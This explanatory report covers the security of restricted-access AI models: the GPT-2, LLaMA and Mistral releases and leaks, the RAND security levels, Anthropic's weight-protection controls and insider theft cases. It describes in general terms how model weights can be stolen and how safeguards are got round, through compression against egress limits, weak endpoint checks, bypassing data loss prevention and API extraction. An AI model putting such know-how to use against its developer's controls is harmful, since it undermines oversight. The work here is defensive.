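# Security of restricted-access AI models against supply-chain and insider threats

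## What restricted release is, and its first leaks (2019 to 2024)

Restricted release means offering an AI model only to chosen people or organisations instead of to the public. Developers use it when they consider a model valuable to some users but too dangerous to give to everyone. A recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American laboratory Anthropic gave to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and did not plan to sell generally. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic restricted the model because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic expected broad availability to speed up attacks on the major operating systems and browsers.

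A developer that picks trustworthy partners can still lose control of a model through a supplier, third-party software, a member of staff, or an internet address that a stranger guesses.

How much the developer loses depends on how it shares the model. A language model consists of numbers, often many billions of them, called model weights, which the developer sets by training and stores in files. Anyone with a copy of the weights and large enough computers can run the model without its developer. The developer can send a partner the files, or it can provide hosted access, where the weights stay on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company and the partner sends questions and gets answers over the network. The developer can withdraw hosted access.

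*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the choices more finely, into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Developers can restrict release at several of these levels, because they can require approval for a download as well as for a hosted service.

### The path of one request

Suppose a bank is an approved partner under hosted access, and a security analyst there wants the model to search a payment program for flaws. The analyst signs in on a work laptop, using an account that the bank's IT staff created. The IT staff can also create other accounts. The analyst may be a contractor from another firm rather than a bank employee.

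The analyst opens a program that sends questions to the model. The bank's developers wrote some of this program, but like most modern software it also relies on packages by outside authors. Packages that a program needs in order to run are called dependencies. The program reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. It attaches an API key to the request, a secret string that identifies the bank's account. Code anywhere in the program can usually read that key, including code by an author whom nobody at the bank has met. The bank may also route its requests through a gateway, which is software or an outside service that keeps the keys for several AI providers in one place and tracks spending.

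The request then goes to an endpoint, which is a network address together with the name of a model. A cloud company may own the computers behind it. A program at the endpoint looks up the key and checks whether that account may use the model named in the request. The restriction depends entirely on this check. If an engineer has configured it to accept any valid key for any model, a person who has a key and works out a restricted model's name can use that model without approval.

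A request that passes the check may next go through a blocking classifier, a separate program that stops requests or answers on dangerous subjects. It then reaches the machines that hold the weights. The laboratory's engineers can access those machines, and some of the cloud company's administrators may be able to as well. The answer returns along the same path. At some point, a server should add a line to an access log, recording who used which model, when and from where. Some staff at the laboratory's vendors, the outside companies that supply it with work, software, testing or computers, may also use the model through their own accounts.

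The laboratory vetted the bank, but probably not the developers of the bank's software packages or the company behind the gateway. A weakness at either can let unvetted people reach the model.

### Three things to lose and four ways to lose them

A leak can give unauthorized people the model's weights, the ability to use the model, or knowledge about it. These leaks differ a good deal in how serious they are and how long their effects last.

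Losing the weights is the most serious breach. Delaney and colleagues point out that theft of the weights takes a model entirely out of its developer's control. The thief can retrain it to remove the safety measures and run it at any scale without the developer seeing any of this.

An outsider who can use a model but has no copy of it can still do harm with its answers, but must keep returning to the developer's computers, where someone may notice. Misuse by insiders is harder to spot because they have authorized access. It can also be more dangerous because, as Delaney and colleagues note, staff sometimes work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters.

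Knowledge covers the model's design, the training methods, the layout of the security systems and the names of endpoints. It also includes the fact that a model exists, which an accidental data leak at Anthropic revealed in March 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators who review several companies could carry tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with a system rather than from documents, from one laboratory to its rival. Knowledge also helps with the other losses, since a person who knows a model's name is closer to using it.

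Security specialists call two of the four routes, vendors and dependencies, the supply chain. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through one of them. An insider is anyone who misuses legitimate access, including employees, contractors and a partner's staff. Guessing the address works when the name is predictable and the check behind it is weak, and it requires no accomplice or stolen software.

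| Route | Weights | Use of the model | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Exposed if the vendor stores or runs the model | Exposed if its staff hold accounts | Exposed by most kinds of work for a laboratory |
| Dependencies | Exposed if the package runs on machines that can read the weights | Exposed through stolen API keys | Exposed if the program can read internal documents or code |
| Insiders | Exposed to those who can copy the files | Exposed to every account holder | Exposed |
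| Guessed addresses | Safe, unless the address leads to stored files | Exposed if the check on accounts is weak | Slightly exposed: a reply confirms that the model exists |

Most cells in the table depend on how much access someone granted beforehand. This is the reasoning behind least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. In the bank's case, the analyst's key would open only one model and expire when the project ended, and the gateway would hold only keys the bank used. A thief who stole the analyst's key would then get one model for a few weeks instead of everything the bank had.

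Least privilege slows work down. Someone has to decide what each task needs, people wait for permissions, and researchers who want to try an unplanned experiment find they lack the access. Permissions also accumulate, because they are quick to grant and there is little urgency to remove them. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count how many people hold each tier of access to their internal models and to give regulators the figures in confidence. Even when applied diligently, least privilege does not stop misuse by people who need broad access to do their jobs.

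### GPT-2: a model held back for nine months (2019)

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, along with the training data and training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion about publishing such systems.

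OpenAI then published progressively larger versions, a method it called staged release. A model with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the largest versions with partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names four: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. OpenAI gave partners the model itself under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both, so even this small programme involved a choice between sending files and hosting a service.

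The agreement was strict on paper. A partner could use the model only for purposes OpenAI had approved and could not pass it to third parties. The partner had to report on its research every four weeks and submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was very small. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

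These terms gave a partner strong reasons to be careful, but they were only promises. Ending the agreement would have ended the partner's right to use the model, but it would not have removed the file from a university's server.

Independent replication weakened the restriction on GPT-2. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University each rebuilt the model. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to researchers. The Brown group published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that obscurity was no longer workable, since OpenAI had already described the model and released its smaller versions. When OpenAI published the full weights in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other organisations had released larger models.

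OpenAI guarded GPT-2's weights but published enough about how it was made for others to build a similar model. GPT-2 is a fairly weak test of sharing models with partners, because four institutions held or used it for a few months and anyone who badly wanted a similar model could soon get one elsewhere.

### The case for structured access (2022)

Most of the debate after GPT-2 was about which papers, code and weights a laboratory should publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, thought this was too narrow. A developer cannot take back information it has shared, and the recipient can easily pass it on. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's recipients carefully, but this approach, which Shevlane called selective disclosure, still has both problems.

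His alternative treats a model as a tool as well as a piece of information, since people can use a tool without having the plans for it. The developer must restrict what users can do with the model and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are much easier when the model runs in the cloud than when it runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered through an API in 2020 without releasing the weights.

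Restricted release has drawbacks. Solaiman observes that users of a hosted model can usually do little more than enter text and read the result, which limits what outside researchers can learn about it. Closed systems also leave more power with the few companies rich enough to build them, and those companies decide who may examine their work. An API can also leak information about the models behind it. Outsiders used testing software from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models from the answers OpenAI's API returned, without obtaining the weights.

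Hosting also protects weights only if no other copy is accessible. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

### LLaMA: a week from approval to public download (2023)

Meta instead sent model files to researchers. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It wanted researchers without huge computing budgets to be able to study the inner workings of such models. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a noncommercial research licence and case-by-case approval for applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Meta said the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

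On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a link to the full set of weights on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone also asked Meta, on the company's own code page, to add the torrent to the official instructions.

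Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Cox, in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, found that Meta was sending takedown requests and that at least one page hosting the model had gone offline. Such requests work against a website with an owner but do little against a torrent, and in June two US senators still described the model as available to anyone in the world.

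Solaiman had described this weakness the month before. She wrote that requiring approval for downloads is unreliable because researchers share things within their circles, and the developer cannot see whether a user lends out a login or sends the weights to a friend. She still thought approval had some value as a barrier. But it fails if even one recipient leaks the weights. To use invented but optimistic numbers, if each of 1,000 approved researchers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. Better vetting would reduce that risk, but each new approval would add to it.

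Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak regrettable but predictable. In their letter (US Senate, 2023), they asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. They also asked whether it had considered offering an API or a protected environment on its own computers instead, either of which would have kept the weights at Meta. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows kinds of research and testing that are harder with closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

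Chris Meserole, who led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. That seems right about the week in question, because a restriction that only honest people observe keeps out researchers who would have looked for faults but doesn't stop malicious actors.

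Meta said it would continue its open research, as Fortune (2023) reported, and in July 2023 it released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, with weights that businesses could use too. Releasing weights openly is a consistent response to leaks if the developer is content for anyone to have the model, but it doesn't help if the developer considers the model too dangerous to publish.

### Mistral: a customer's employee (January 2024)

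The next leak came through a business partner. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unknown language model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, people spent several days guessing where it came from. The model did unusually well on common tests, approaching GPT-4 on one, and it took input in the same format as models from the French company Mistral.

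According to Dataconomy (2024), Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch confirmed the leaked model's origin on 31 January and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Mistral had quickly built the model on top of Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers, and had distributed it what Mensch called "quite openly". He described it as an old model and said the company had made good progress since.

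The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had reduced the precision of its numbers so that it would run on less powerful computers. Mensch said it also carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the file. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to trace the employee. A watermark takes little effort to add and may deter someone who knows about it, but it can help trace a leak only after it has happened.

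Mistral hardly tried to get the model back. Mensch commented under the files that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign that the company wanted them removed. Removing them would have achieved little, because within days another user had published a version in the longer number format, and others merged the model with other models. One of the merged models, Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF*, carries a notice that it derives from a leaked asset and has no licence.

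The leak did little harm because the model was old and Mistral was about to surpass it. How the model leaked matters more. Mistral had chosen the customer, but it had no power to supervise the employee, whom the customer had presumably chosen. Hosted access would have prevented this leak, because the employee would have had a login but no model file. However, Mistral would have had to pay for the computers, and its customers would have had to send it their data, which some customers buy a copy of a model to avoid.

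### Files and accounts

A company cannot recall a copied file, so Meta's requests and Mistral's casual response had much the same effect on the copies already in circulation. If either company had hosted its model instead, a dishonest user could still have lent out a login or published an API key, but the company could have cancelled it the same afternoon.

The industry had reasons other than these leaks to adopt hosted access. Hosting lets a company charge for each use and keep its methods from competitors. OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 through an API since 2020, and by March 2023, as Cox noted, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all kept their newest models behind consumer products or APIs. The leaks did show that a laboratory sharing a model with selected outsiders could not rely on an application form and a licence to keep the files from spreading. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*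 (2026) proposes offering the most capable systems through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity checks, logging and a means of revoking access, so that each use can be traced to an accountable party.

Restricted release also hinders research somewhat less than it used to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes ways for outside evaluators to examine parts of a model's inner workings through an API without receiving its weights. The developer has to build and staff this access, and it still decides who gets it.

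Hosted access leaves a good deal unprotected. Closing an account helps only after someone has noticed the misuse, and the laboratory can't tell a stolen key from a legitimate one unless it keeps an access log and somebody reads it. Closing the account also doesn't recall the model's answers, so if the model has already written a working attack on a piece of software, the user still has it. The restriction also depends on the check at the endpoint, which is how outsiders could gain access to a hosted model as closely held as Mythos Preview in April 2026.

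Under restricted release, the weights remain on the machines of the laboratory and its cloud suppliers, within reach of the people and programs that keep those machines running. They are worth more to a thief because the public cannot download them. How hard they are to steal depends on who is trying, and RAND, an American research institute, has built a scale of five security levels on that basis.

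## Security levels and what laboratories promise to stop (2024 to 2026)

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale. Sella Nevo and five co-authors based the report largely on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at companies building the most capable models. The report covers the theft and copying of weights but not the misuse of a legitimate API, so a laboratory could reach a high level on the scale and still let strangers use its model through a badly configured endpoint.

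RAND concentrated on weights partly because a stolen model is cheap to run. It put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) fill terabytes, while an engineer can memorize the model's design.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

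RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for one operation, and gave each class a security level meant to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The table pairs them with some of the measures RAND asks for. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Size of one operation | Some of what the level adds |
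|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, reviews of suppliers' security, outside testing |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an inventory of all software, two independent layers of security |
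| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies on ordinary business | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

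RAND thinks a system at one of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 SL4-type attacks a year.

SL3 is the first level that tries to stop insiders. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, because that level makes no attempt to stop them. SL3 gives fewer people access to the weights and has those people use a software interface that lets them work with the model but not easily copy it. Some of the experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. The exact number matters less with a good interface, because researchers can then run most experiments without being able to copy the weights.

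SL4 is much more demanding than SL3. RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or software at critical points, wants laboratories to vet their investors, and expects them to give up much convenience and productivity. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others believed no system would seriously hinder a top state. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, so a company's claim to have reached one does not mean it has passed a test.

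### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

To work out which defences each level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. It included a technique if somebody had used it in a real attack or enough experts vouched for it. The experts rated how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against a company with only SL1 protection. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the technique it stops. Eight techniques are probably beyond the three weaker classes but within reach of the two stronger ones, so a company worried only about criminals can postpone defending against them.

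The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave much more varied answers about supply-chain attacks and the recruitment of staff. This makes the ratings less reliable for two of the attack routes that matter most to a restricted model.

RAND splits supply-chain attacks into three vectors, one of which is services and equipment. Thieves got the financial information of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other firms, through one of Okta's vendors, and from there gained access to 366 companies.

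Attackers can also get in through software dependencies. In 2018 someone added malicious code as a dependency of a widely used JavaScript package, and it was downloaded 8 million times before anyone noticed, nearly two months later. AI developers have faced a similar attack, in which someone replaced a dependency in test versions of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models, and took sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

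The remaining way in is through a vendor that holds a customer's data or logins. Attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to enter the network of the US government's personnel office and took tens of millions of background-check records.

At SL3, RAND wants suppliers' security to match the laboratory's own. That would have helped in the Okta and personnel-office cases, but it is expensive for a small contractor, and somebody has to check that the contractor complies.

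Five more vectors work through people: bribery or persuasion, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, gaining leverage over the company (by investing in it, for instance), and access that its executives knowingly grant. RAND thinks recruitment is easier than most people imagine, because recruiters can lie about whom they represent. For example, a recruiter might approach an employee who believes AI progress should slow down and claim to be slowing it. Ana Montes, whose recruiters picked her for her political views, spied for Cuba inside the American intelligence services for well over a decade.

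Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness elsewhere, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server.

Knowledge is even harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make models better or cheaper, and counted 44 attack vectors. Their experts judged several of these feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, former employees and tampering with software packages. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing systems and knowledge so that a breach of one part doesn't expose the others. It suits weights better than insights, because a laboratory can isolate its weights, but researchers do worse research when they can't talk to each other. A company may reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and settle for level 2 on its insights.

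### Work towards SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's participants include laboratory decision-makers, chip providers and data-centre operators. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), deals mainly with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

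The draft puts all development of a protected model on a network with no outside connection. The machines on that network that read the weights sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on bandwidth at the enclave's edge should prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails, and any larger transfer must go on encrypted drives. Staff fall into five tiers of vetting and monitoring. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and only in pairs.

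These measures would change how laboratories work. Companies that train one model across several sites must move large amounts of data between those sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the bandwidth limit may make this infeasible. They also don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks.

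The draft is poorly suited to restricted release. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research. A partner such as the bank in the earlier example can't send requests to a network with no outside connection, so the laboratory would have to keep a working copy of the weights somewhere less isolated. RAND, facing the same difficulty, exempted weights in production use from full isolation and called for research into specialised hardware to protect them. For now, a model that partners use over the internet has to rely on weaker protection than SL5.

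### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, covers models that could be of real help in causing grave harm, such as by making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, states that the aim is to keep model weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. It describes ten notable controls.

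Anthropic issued its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the report's length as 186 pages. The weight-security appendix has the same ten controls, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the controls without revealing which six, so outsiders know what the controls are for but little about how well they work.

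| Control | How it works | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Cap how fast data can leave sensitive networks | A quick copy of terabytes of weights |
| Two-party approval | A second employee must agree before anyone gets access to weights | One dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's account |
| Lists of permitted programs | Staff devices run only software that Anthropic has approved | Malware, however it arrives |
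| Hardware keys | A physical key completes the login and works only with the genuine site | Fake login pages |
| Device authorisation | Only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems with weights | A thief with a stolen password and their own laptop |
| Storage restrictions | Cloud rules refuse to write weights outside approved places | Stray copies, careless or deliberate |
| Hourly re-authentication | Privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour | Long use of a stolen login session |
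| Network segmentation | Walls separate sensitive systems from the rest | An intruder working inwards from a weak system |
| Central monitoring | Software gathers logs in one place and flags unusual patterns | Attacks that unfold slowly enough for staff to react |
| Source-location rules | Systems reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations | Stolen credentials used from the attacker's computers |

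Four of the ten measures (hardware keys, device authorisation, hourly re-authentication and source-location rules) mostly make stolen logins less useful. They would hinder an attacker like the one who breached the personnel office with a subcontractor's credential. They do much less against an employee at an approved computer in an approved place, who passes all four checks during normal work. Two-party approval matters more in that case, but it takes a colleague's time at every request and fails if the colleague approves without reviewing the request.

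A list of permitted programs can also miss malicious dependencies. If Anthropic approves a program and a package it depends on later becomes malicious, the bad code may run under the approved program's name. Preventing this requires checking the packages themselves. Anthropic planned such checks in October 2024, and its policy page still includes the plan (Anthropic, 2026). The plan calls for scanning every third-party package, recording where each package came from, dividing staff and data into compartments, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

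The ten controls don't include package scanning or bait. Anthropic may well do both, since it calls the ten only "notable", but the plan was explicitly non-binding. According to the February report, Anthropic has given up specific lists of required controls because it found them "overly rigid". The ten therefore describe what Anthropic does, and it could drop one without breaking a promise. Anthropic also doesn't always follow its own procedures. In April 2026, it admitted in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to errors in several processes, including security, during the development of Mythos Preview. It thought the errors posed no significant risk with that model but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

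### What a limit on outgoing data can do

The reasoning behind the egress limit is unusually easy to check. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 1 terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would transfer them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

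Slowing a theft gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If the daily chance of detection is 2 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a theft lasting 93 days succeeds about 15 per cent of the time, while one lasting 2.2 hours almost always succeeds.

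The thief can speed up the theft by compressing the file. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter and, after some retraining, it lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a common test of knowledge. With the same compression, the thief could copy out the trillion-parameter model in 13 days instead of 93, and the chance of success would rise to about 76 per cent. Nobody has shown that this works on a model of that size, although Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress more easily. A laboratory should therefore take the compressed size into account when it sets its limit.

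A cap on the total data leaving a data centre gives a firmer guarantee than a cap on transfer speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use. But customers' answers have to leave too, and a strict cap may block them. The paper proposes compressing the answers, since text generally shrinks more than weights do. It also suggests letting the most capable model send only very short replies to a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

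RAND's experts disagreed about how much these measures would inconvenience users. Some thought limits on output were extremely useful and nearly harmless, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate work.

Restricted release makes it easier to limit outgoing data, because fewer users need less of it. Brown and colleagues model an ordinary user as someone who receives ten pages of text a day, roughly 30 kilobytes. A million such users receive a terabyte of answers in about a month, so a thief could try to hide the weights among them. Ten thousand users would take about nine years to receive that much, and a cap of 1 megabit a second would be well above what their answers require. Programs that work unattended all day produce far more text, so a real cybersecurity partner would have a smaller margin under the cap.

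*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a laboratory with an egress limit also check its users' identities and allow outgoing messages only in reply to incoming requests. A thief would then need an accomplice with an account, whom the laboratory could identify.

Egress limits do not stop an insider who copies the weights to a portable drive and walks out. Brown and colleagues leave that case out of their calculations. Laboratories have to rely on guards, storage restrictions and two-party approval to prevent this kind of theft.

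Bandwidth limits also don't stop someone who only uses the model. One person's answers for a day total about 30 kilobytes, which a 1-megabit connection can carry in a quarter of a second, and a description of a serious software flaw may be much shorter. Neither bandwidth limits nor the other nine controls check whether a user has permission, because they cover the systems that hold the weights and the staff who run them. Contractors who used Mythos Preview with an improperly obtained API key in April 2026 did not access the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Stopping them would have required a better check on which account could call which model.

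### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. With confidential computing, the chip keeps the weights encrypted except in a protected area that the machine's operating system can't read. Before it gets the decryption key, the chip proves which code it is running with a cryptographic signature, a step called attestation.

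Confidential computing would be especially useful where a cloud company hosts the model. If the technology worked as intended, a dishonest administrator at the cloud company could control the machine but still not read the weights. Anthropic, for example, offers its main commercial models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly.

RAND placed confidential computing at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a protected area in a separate processor. Commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attack, and they can't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to cause a leak. New chip features take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants these gaps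 closed has to press its suppliers long before it needs them.

### Other laboratories

The other laboratories' commitments are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In 2024 RAND observed that voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied security to how dangerous a model was, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. OpenAI's chief information security officer and several Anthropic staff have since contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Contributing also doesn't commit a company to meeting the standard.

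Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers harden the systems around a model from training through to use, log and monitor those systems, and find weights stored in the wrong place. It also recommends that other applications reach the model only through a narrow interface, much as RAND does at SL3. Anthropic, by contrast, reports having its ten controls in place.

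Google DeepMind is also concerned that models could be stolen through their APIs, without a break-in. Researchers have recovered approximate weights or design details by sending a model many requests, and a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers. It is uncertain how much of a dangerous ability an imitator could copy this way, because the original model may refuse to demonstrate it. Google DeepMind says that if the threat proves real, developers will need to detect such attempts and limit how fast users can make requests. A restricted model has fewer users to monitor, but each may be allowed to ask questions that a public model would refuse to answer.

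### Whom Anthropic does not promise to stop

ASL-3 explicitly excludes three groups that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop: state-sponsored programmes that target it specifically, the ten or so other groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks, and "sophisticated insiders". The last name is misleading because Anthropic defines these insiders by access rather than skill. They either have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to those systems.

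Until May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people whom a government had recruited or coerced. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders whether or not a state had compromised them, and called the revision minor.

Anthropic promises less under ASL-3 than RAND expects of SL3, despite the shared number. Both levels cover criminal groups and industrial spies. RAND also expects SL3 to stop insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. Anthropic promises protection only against "unsophisticated" insiders, which excludes the people who work most closely with the weights.

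Anthropic's reason is that defending against such people, and against the most capable states, would take more investment in security than it has made so far. In August it added that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. It expects the task to get harder because new computers keep arriving from suppliers whose security varies, attackers' abilities improve along with the models, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as laboratories block other ways of copying or misusing a model. In explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic said it had expected to work with governments on safeguards that are "difficult for one company to achieve alone", and that only parts of its original plan had worked out.

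Critics accept that no company can stop every spy agency, but object to putting insiders in the same category. They estimate that the policy's definition of sophisticated insiders covers hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, some of whom work for other companies and have interests at odds with Anthropic's. They argue that someone reading the policy quickly would miss this. The critics also distinguish between permission to work with weights and permission to move them to new machines without extensive logging. Someone who is only allowed to work with the weights but moves them this way has still committed a breach, which a security standard could promise to prevent.

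The critics have the stronger argument about insiders. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, and Anthropic says it already defends against crime syndicates. Some of Anthropic's ten controls would hinder an insider. An engineer who wanted to steal the weights would need a colleague's approval, a place to put the file and a way past the egress limit. But Anthropic doesn't promise that these obstacles would be enough, so much depends on whom it hires and how closely it watches them.

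## Employees as a route out (2022 to 2026)

At least three engineers at large American AI companies have been publicly accused of stealing their employers' secrets or trying to. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google. xAI has sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, and federal prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, with hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. The accusations against Li and Alfozan are still unproven.

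### Google: nineteen months before anyone looked

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its AI data centres, which gave him access to confidential material about them. He began uploading that material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files when they first charged him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

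By the trial, the total was more than 2,000 pages of documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists their subjects as Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A rival could use such documents to build the machines that train a large model, but the convictions do not concern any model's weights.

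The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* mentions guards, badge readers and cameras at most Google building entrances. Google also ran data loss prevention software, which tries to stop confidential files from leaving a network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding got past it by copying text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google door in December 2023, so that he appeared to be at work in California while he was in China.

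According to the indictment, Google noticed another upload that month. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files.

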